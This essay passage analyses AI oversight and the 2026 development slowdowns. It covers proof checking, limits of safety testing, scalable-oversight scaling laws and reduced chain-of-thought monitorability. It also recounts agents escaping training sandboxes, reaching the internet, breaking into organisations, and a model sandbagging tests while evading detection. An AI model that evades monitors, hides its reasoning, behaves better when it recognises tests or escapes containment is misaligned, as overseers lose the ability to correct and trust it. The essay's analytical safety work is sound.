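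Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they published their records so that others could check their interpretation. They repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer systems may do better.

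### What a proof checker adds

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on a reviewer's taste or patience. In the programming language Lean, an author can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so it works even on proofs written by an AI that nobody trusts.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and that a typical result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At that rate, AI can write proofs far faster than mathematicians can read them.

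Because of errors, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it later corrected others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or fixable. He is more worried about the proofs without Lean versions and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

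People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, along with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

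In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. The physicists OpenAI had asked to handle the proof later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's announcement could be misleading even if every line of the proof is correct.

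### Why safety has no such checker

Mathematicians had written down what a solution to these problems must prove, but nobody has done this for the claim that an AI system is safe. A formal version of that claim would have to define catastrophe, describe every situation the system might meet, and predict how people and other machines would respond to what it did. Researchers would have to prove the claim for a neural network whose workings they only partly understand. As with proofs about ordinary software, people would still have to decide whether the definitions left anything out.

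Tests are the usual substitute, but they can rule out only fairly common failures. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand similar cases. That still allows up to a thousand failures in a million cases. This also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and no company can safely test what an AI does when it has a real opportunity to take over.

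| Work | How people check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a software flaw | Reproduce the flaw, then try it again on the patched program | Other flaws, including new ones in the patch |
| Proof written in Lean | Run the checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Fix for a known alignment failure | Use several tests, some hidden from the AI | Failures that nobody has measured |
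| Open-ended research | Ask experts who know the question well | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Claim that a new AI is safe | Weigh all the available evidence | Behavior in situations that no test reproduced |

Much of the work on narrow defenses belongs near the top of this table, so people can check it better than they can check most of the research needed to end the risk.

Researchers will at least know if automated alignment research finds no solution, but even a careful company would have no reason to stop if the research contained the honest, unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

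Adding reviewers doesn't help much against mistakes that they all tend to miss. Suppose ten reviewers each miss 20% of serious mistakes. If they miss mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss a given one is about one in ten million. But if 5% of serious mistakes depend on an assumption that every reviewer accepts, the chance is about 5%, and a hundred more reviewers with the same assumption wouldn't reduce it. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to have the same blind spots.

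### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

One proposed way around the shortage of qualified human reviewers is to have a trusted AI supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this might work, using four games between language models in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent that.

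Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Elo is a rating system from chess that converts the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. A lead of 400 points on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success when the other AI leads by 400 points |
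|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The success rates are projections from curves fitted to the games, and they already assume the best number of intermediate overseers.

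Smaller steps make each handover easier but add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues give an overseer's chance of winning as 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the other AI's advantage in that game. Suppose the rules favor overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and skill in the game rises point for point with general capability. An overseer facing an AI that is 400 points more capable would win 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, it would win each step 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, it would win each step 85% of the time and all four 52% of the time. If the rules favored neither side, a single step would be best, with a 9% chance of success.

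Repeated handovers therefore need to be very reliable. If people have a 10% chance of permanently losing control at each handover, the chance that they still have control falls below half after seven handovers, or three and a half years at one handover every six months. A 90% chance of keeping control through ten handovers would require each one to succeed about 99% of the time.

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. In the coding game, general capability helped the AI hiding the fault more than it helped the overseer. This was mainly because a more capable AI's altered programs were more likely to work; the faults that worked were no harder to spot.

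These are weak grounds for predicting how often people would lose control of a real AI. The models were instructed to play their roles, and Engels and colleagues did not run a full chain of handovers. Real overseers could also combine several methods or refuse to approve a system when they were unsure. Still, the study suggests that a company shouldn't assume oversight will keep working through many generations of AI just because it worked for the first one.

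### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Overseers can also look for warning signs in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Chen and colleagues used this text to look for cheating. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, even while deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

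The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decline "substantial". Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide things, so it doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it revealed less.

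Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its processing without writing anything down. Some safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried about later models, fearing that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't follow their models' reasoning at all.

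Behavioral tests have a similar weakness if a model can recognize them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognizes 80% of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Testers would see misbehavior in only 2% of tests. If further training taught the model to recognize 95% of tests, that rate would fall to 0.5%, even if its behavior in real situations stayed the same.

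For this reason, when Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they rejected any fix that made the model more aware of being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding one from a capable model is becoming infeasible. These precautions don't measure how much better a given model behaves when it knows it is being watched.

### How much faster alignment research could go

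AI agents can already speed up the measurable part of alignment research, but the rest may limit the total gain. Suppose half of the work needed for an alignment solution has reliable tests, and AI does that half fifty times as fast while people do the other half at their usual speed. The whole project then goes only about twice as fast. If 90% of the work has reliable tests, the project goes about eight and a half times as fast.

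In the earlier model with a 10% yearly hazard and a 5% solution rate, doubling the solution rate would raise the chance that a solution comes first from 33% to about 50%. Multiplying it by 8.5 would raise the chance to 81%. But if one in five accepted solutions contained an unnoticed fatal error, the 81% would fall to 65%. Nobody knows what share of alignment research people can reliably test, or how often they would accept a false solution.

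Chen and colleagues suggest making one of the harder questions testable by training an AI to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only information about the current one. Researchers could develop it on past generations, whose failures are already known, and then compare its forecasts with how each new model behaves. A good record would give people some reason to trust its forecast about a system they hadn't yet built, although the most important forecast would be about the first AI capable of taking over.

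## What companies and governments have done with extra time

A delay gives the same extra months to alignment researchers and to capability researchers, who greatly outnumber them. People could only argue about which group would use the time better until 2026, when several slowdowns provided some evidence.

### The 2022 argument for buying time

In November 2022, the forum post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on delaying AGI, up from about 20%. They might explain the dangers to AI companies, for example, or design tests that would persuade a company to hold a model back. One project the post recommended, Beth Barnes's work on such tests, grew into METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

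They argued mainly that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. They thought the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one, so a typical researcher could do more good by giving the best ones more time. They also expected late delays to be worth more than early ones, because a year of research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for slowing down once AI can help.

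In the comments on the post, a reader called Linch replied with a rough calculation. If 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 work on making AI more capable, one more alignment researcher increases alignment research by 1/300. To give the field 1/300 more time, a person would have to cancel out the work of 100 capability researchers. Someone who persuades a large company to postpone a model might manage that, but few people could.

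Another commenter thought that people would probably carry out half of the proposed efforts badly and do harm. The commenter considered the other half good ideas, but said the AI companies' own safety and governance teams were already working on them and were more likely to succeed. Larsen was most worried that slowing the more cautious companies would let a less careful one build AGI first. He and his coauthors guessed that the cautious companies were more than six months ahead.

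### Six slowdowns in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing AI if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yet between August and November, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down at least six times.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | Length | What came next |
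|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training that prepares its latest models for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks in August | GPT-6 Astra, from September 3 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Until August 28 | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models at three organizations | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1 |
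| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorized internet access | 11 days in September | Training resumed on October 1 |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures to stay within authorized limits in tests | Release canceled | GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next flagship model | No incident | At least six weeks, from November | Possible start in January |

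In August, OpenAI moved resources toward safety while it paused, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 engineers that month, but the two companies had no agreement with each other. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver has to slow down, but noted that nothing formal required AI companies to do the same.

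OpenAI's September pause is the clearest example of how a company used extra time. OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from the isolated environments it trains them in. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services. They used these to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access.

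OpenAI's pause was meant to contain its own agents, but it also produced a narrow defense for other organizations. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool in widely used web software, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that the error had been gone from Brotli's source code since February, but nobody had known it was a security problem or released a new version. Brotli's developers released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

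Still, OpenAI spent the 11 days mostly on containment. Better isolation makes it harder for a model to escape but doesn't change what the model would do if it got out. Outsiders have also confirmed only part of the work. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified this.

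Meanwhile, capability work barely slowed. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that by November 26 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much faster than GPT-6 Astra at breaking into AISI's hardest network. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra kept one unreliable model from the public, but OpenAI released a successor within about two months.

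AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so 11 days is about a thirteenth of the doubling time. The whole industry would have to stop for 11 days to delay the trend by that much, and only OpenAI stopped.

So companies did use the time for safety, and they found serious problems. But these pauses are weak evidence of what would happen during a delay of several years. Eleven days is enough time to repair a network, but developing a new alignment method would take far longer. Each company also chose when to end its pause, under pressure from competitors who were still training. Nobody knows how many of the same flaws OpenAI would have found if it had run the same tests without pausing.

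### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because it didn't follow an accident. The company postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

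Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Chief executive Dario Amodei described these measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. He said he would extend the delay if the security work was unsatisfactory in January.

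In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still slowed down voluntarily twice within the year. Without the promise, though, nothing would make the company pause when waiting becomes more expensive. Waiting could become more expensive soon, since Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days before it announced the delay.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the reasoning behind the delay the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Fixing 18,000 security problems is useful work that people can check, but it helps with alignment only if alignment failures come mainly from carelessness, and Yudkowsky argues that they don't.

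### Attempts to gain years

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". He hoped for an extra year or two. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the time: running AI systems more carefully, alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and better testing. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it was safe before advancing it further.

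By November 30, he wanted laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones.
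- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is the only one of these that includes a number. If a company trains a new model every six months and can't start the next until the wait is over, a 90-day wait would stretch each generation to nine months. Four generations would then take three years instead of two, providing the extra year Amodei wants. A 60-day wait would add about eight months. Both gains are upper limits, because companies could keep using older models and human researchers during the wait.

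On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said regulators or companies would raise the limit as safety methods improved. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control over the future. Neither company has given a figure for its capability limits, so nobody can yet tell how much extra time they would provide.

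Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that some critics suspect a slowdown could strengthen the largest companies just as others try to catch up. Amodei's proposed law partly addresses this concern because it would apply only to frontier companies, but a company that approached the frontier would face the limits too.

The other common objection is that China would take the lead, but if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Chinese developers train on American models' answers and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely.

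A company that gives up computing power also loses relatively little ground, because each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. If the computing power behind the best models grew tenfold every year, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall less than four months behind schedule. A lead of 13 or 14 months still wouldn't cover a complete two-year halt by American companies alone, but it might cover the moderate slowdown Amodei proposes.

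### What governments agreed to

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. As the Associated Press reported, the accord leaves them to police themselves, and it has no legal force. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

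The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to also share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

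Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American companies needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

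None of these agreements limits what anyone may train. An incident channel could still help lead to a stronger agreement, since the draft treaty would also start with measures that let each side see more of the other's work. In terms of the earlier model, the talks might have raised the solution rate a little, but they haven't stopped any project, which would have lowered the hazard rate.

Laws have taken effect slowly. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026, two years after the act came into force. The EU also postponed some of the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and others to August 2028. If AISI's trend continues, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete will grow more than tenfold during the 16 months of the first postponement. New York's law on frontier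 AI, which the legislature passed in June 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

A law that requires a safety test before each release doesn't have to be rewritten every time AI improves, because it will apply even to models that nobody had imagined when it passed. But legislatures take a year or more to pass and apply such laws, so a company's pause of a few weeks is too short to help them. Governments may act faster on narrow defenses. Mowshowitz reported in November that the United States had adopted a national policy on screening DNA orders.

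### Whether one round of repairs lasts

Even a well-used pause might have only a temporary effect. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a mathematical model of what happens as AI systems do more of the work of creating their successors. It divides this work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee. Four quantities largely determine the uncooperative share, *q*:

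- Leakage is the proportion of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI.
- Propagation is how well uncooperative AI passes on its traits, compared with cooperative AI.
- Coverage is *m*/(*m* + *e*), where *m* is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and fixes, and *e* is the stock of ways that misbehavior can escape notice.
- The fix rate is how fast developers correct the problems they have found.

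The stock *e* grows because more automation creates more activity to monitor, even if no AI tries to hide anything, and because uncooperative AIs work on evading detection.

A simplified version without human labor shows how much coverage matters. In it, both kinds of AI propagate equally well, and fixing an uncooperative AI makes it cooperative. If *k* is the leakage and *f* is the share of misbehavior that developers have fixed, *q* settles where *q*/(1 − *q*) = *k*(1 − *f*)/*f*. With 5% leakage, *q* settles just below 5% if developers have fixed half of all misbehavior, and at 17% if they have fixed only a fifth.

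In the full model, with EleutherAI's central estimates, *q* starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Developers could keep it below 10% by tripling their monitoring effort, fixing known problems six times as fast, or halving the leakage. Lowering only the starting share makes no lasting difference, because *q* returns to the same level. If a company cleaned up its systems during a pause and then went back to its old balance of safety and capability work, *q* would probably return to that level too.

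The model measures time by the growth of AI labor, so slowing safety and capability work equally would only stretch the same path over more years. Slowing the growth of AI labor helps if safety work continues at full speed. EleutherAI applies this reasoning to a much worse case, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, with 90% leakage. Keeping *q* just above 10% would then take about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing. The group finds this plausible if developers slow AI progress to a tenth of its speed and invest ten times as much in safety.

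Companies would also have trouble telling when to end a pause. In the model, only 35% of simulated futures end well. Among futures where observed misbehavior is no higher than today's by the time AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, 60% end well. But every future that ends well has almost the same record of observed misbehavior as one that ends badly.

EleutherAI had to guess several of the most important numbers, and it treats all present misbehavior as the kind that spreads to later systems. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5%. The model also holds policy fixed, so developers never respond to bad news by pausing or moving engineers to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic did both in 2026. If companies respond more strongly as misbehavior increases, the outcome should be better than the model predicts. But most of the 2026 responses came only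 after agents had broken into other organizations' computers or reached the internet without permission.
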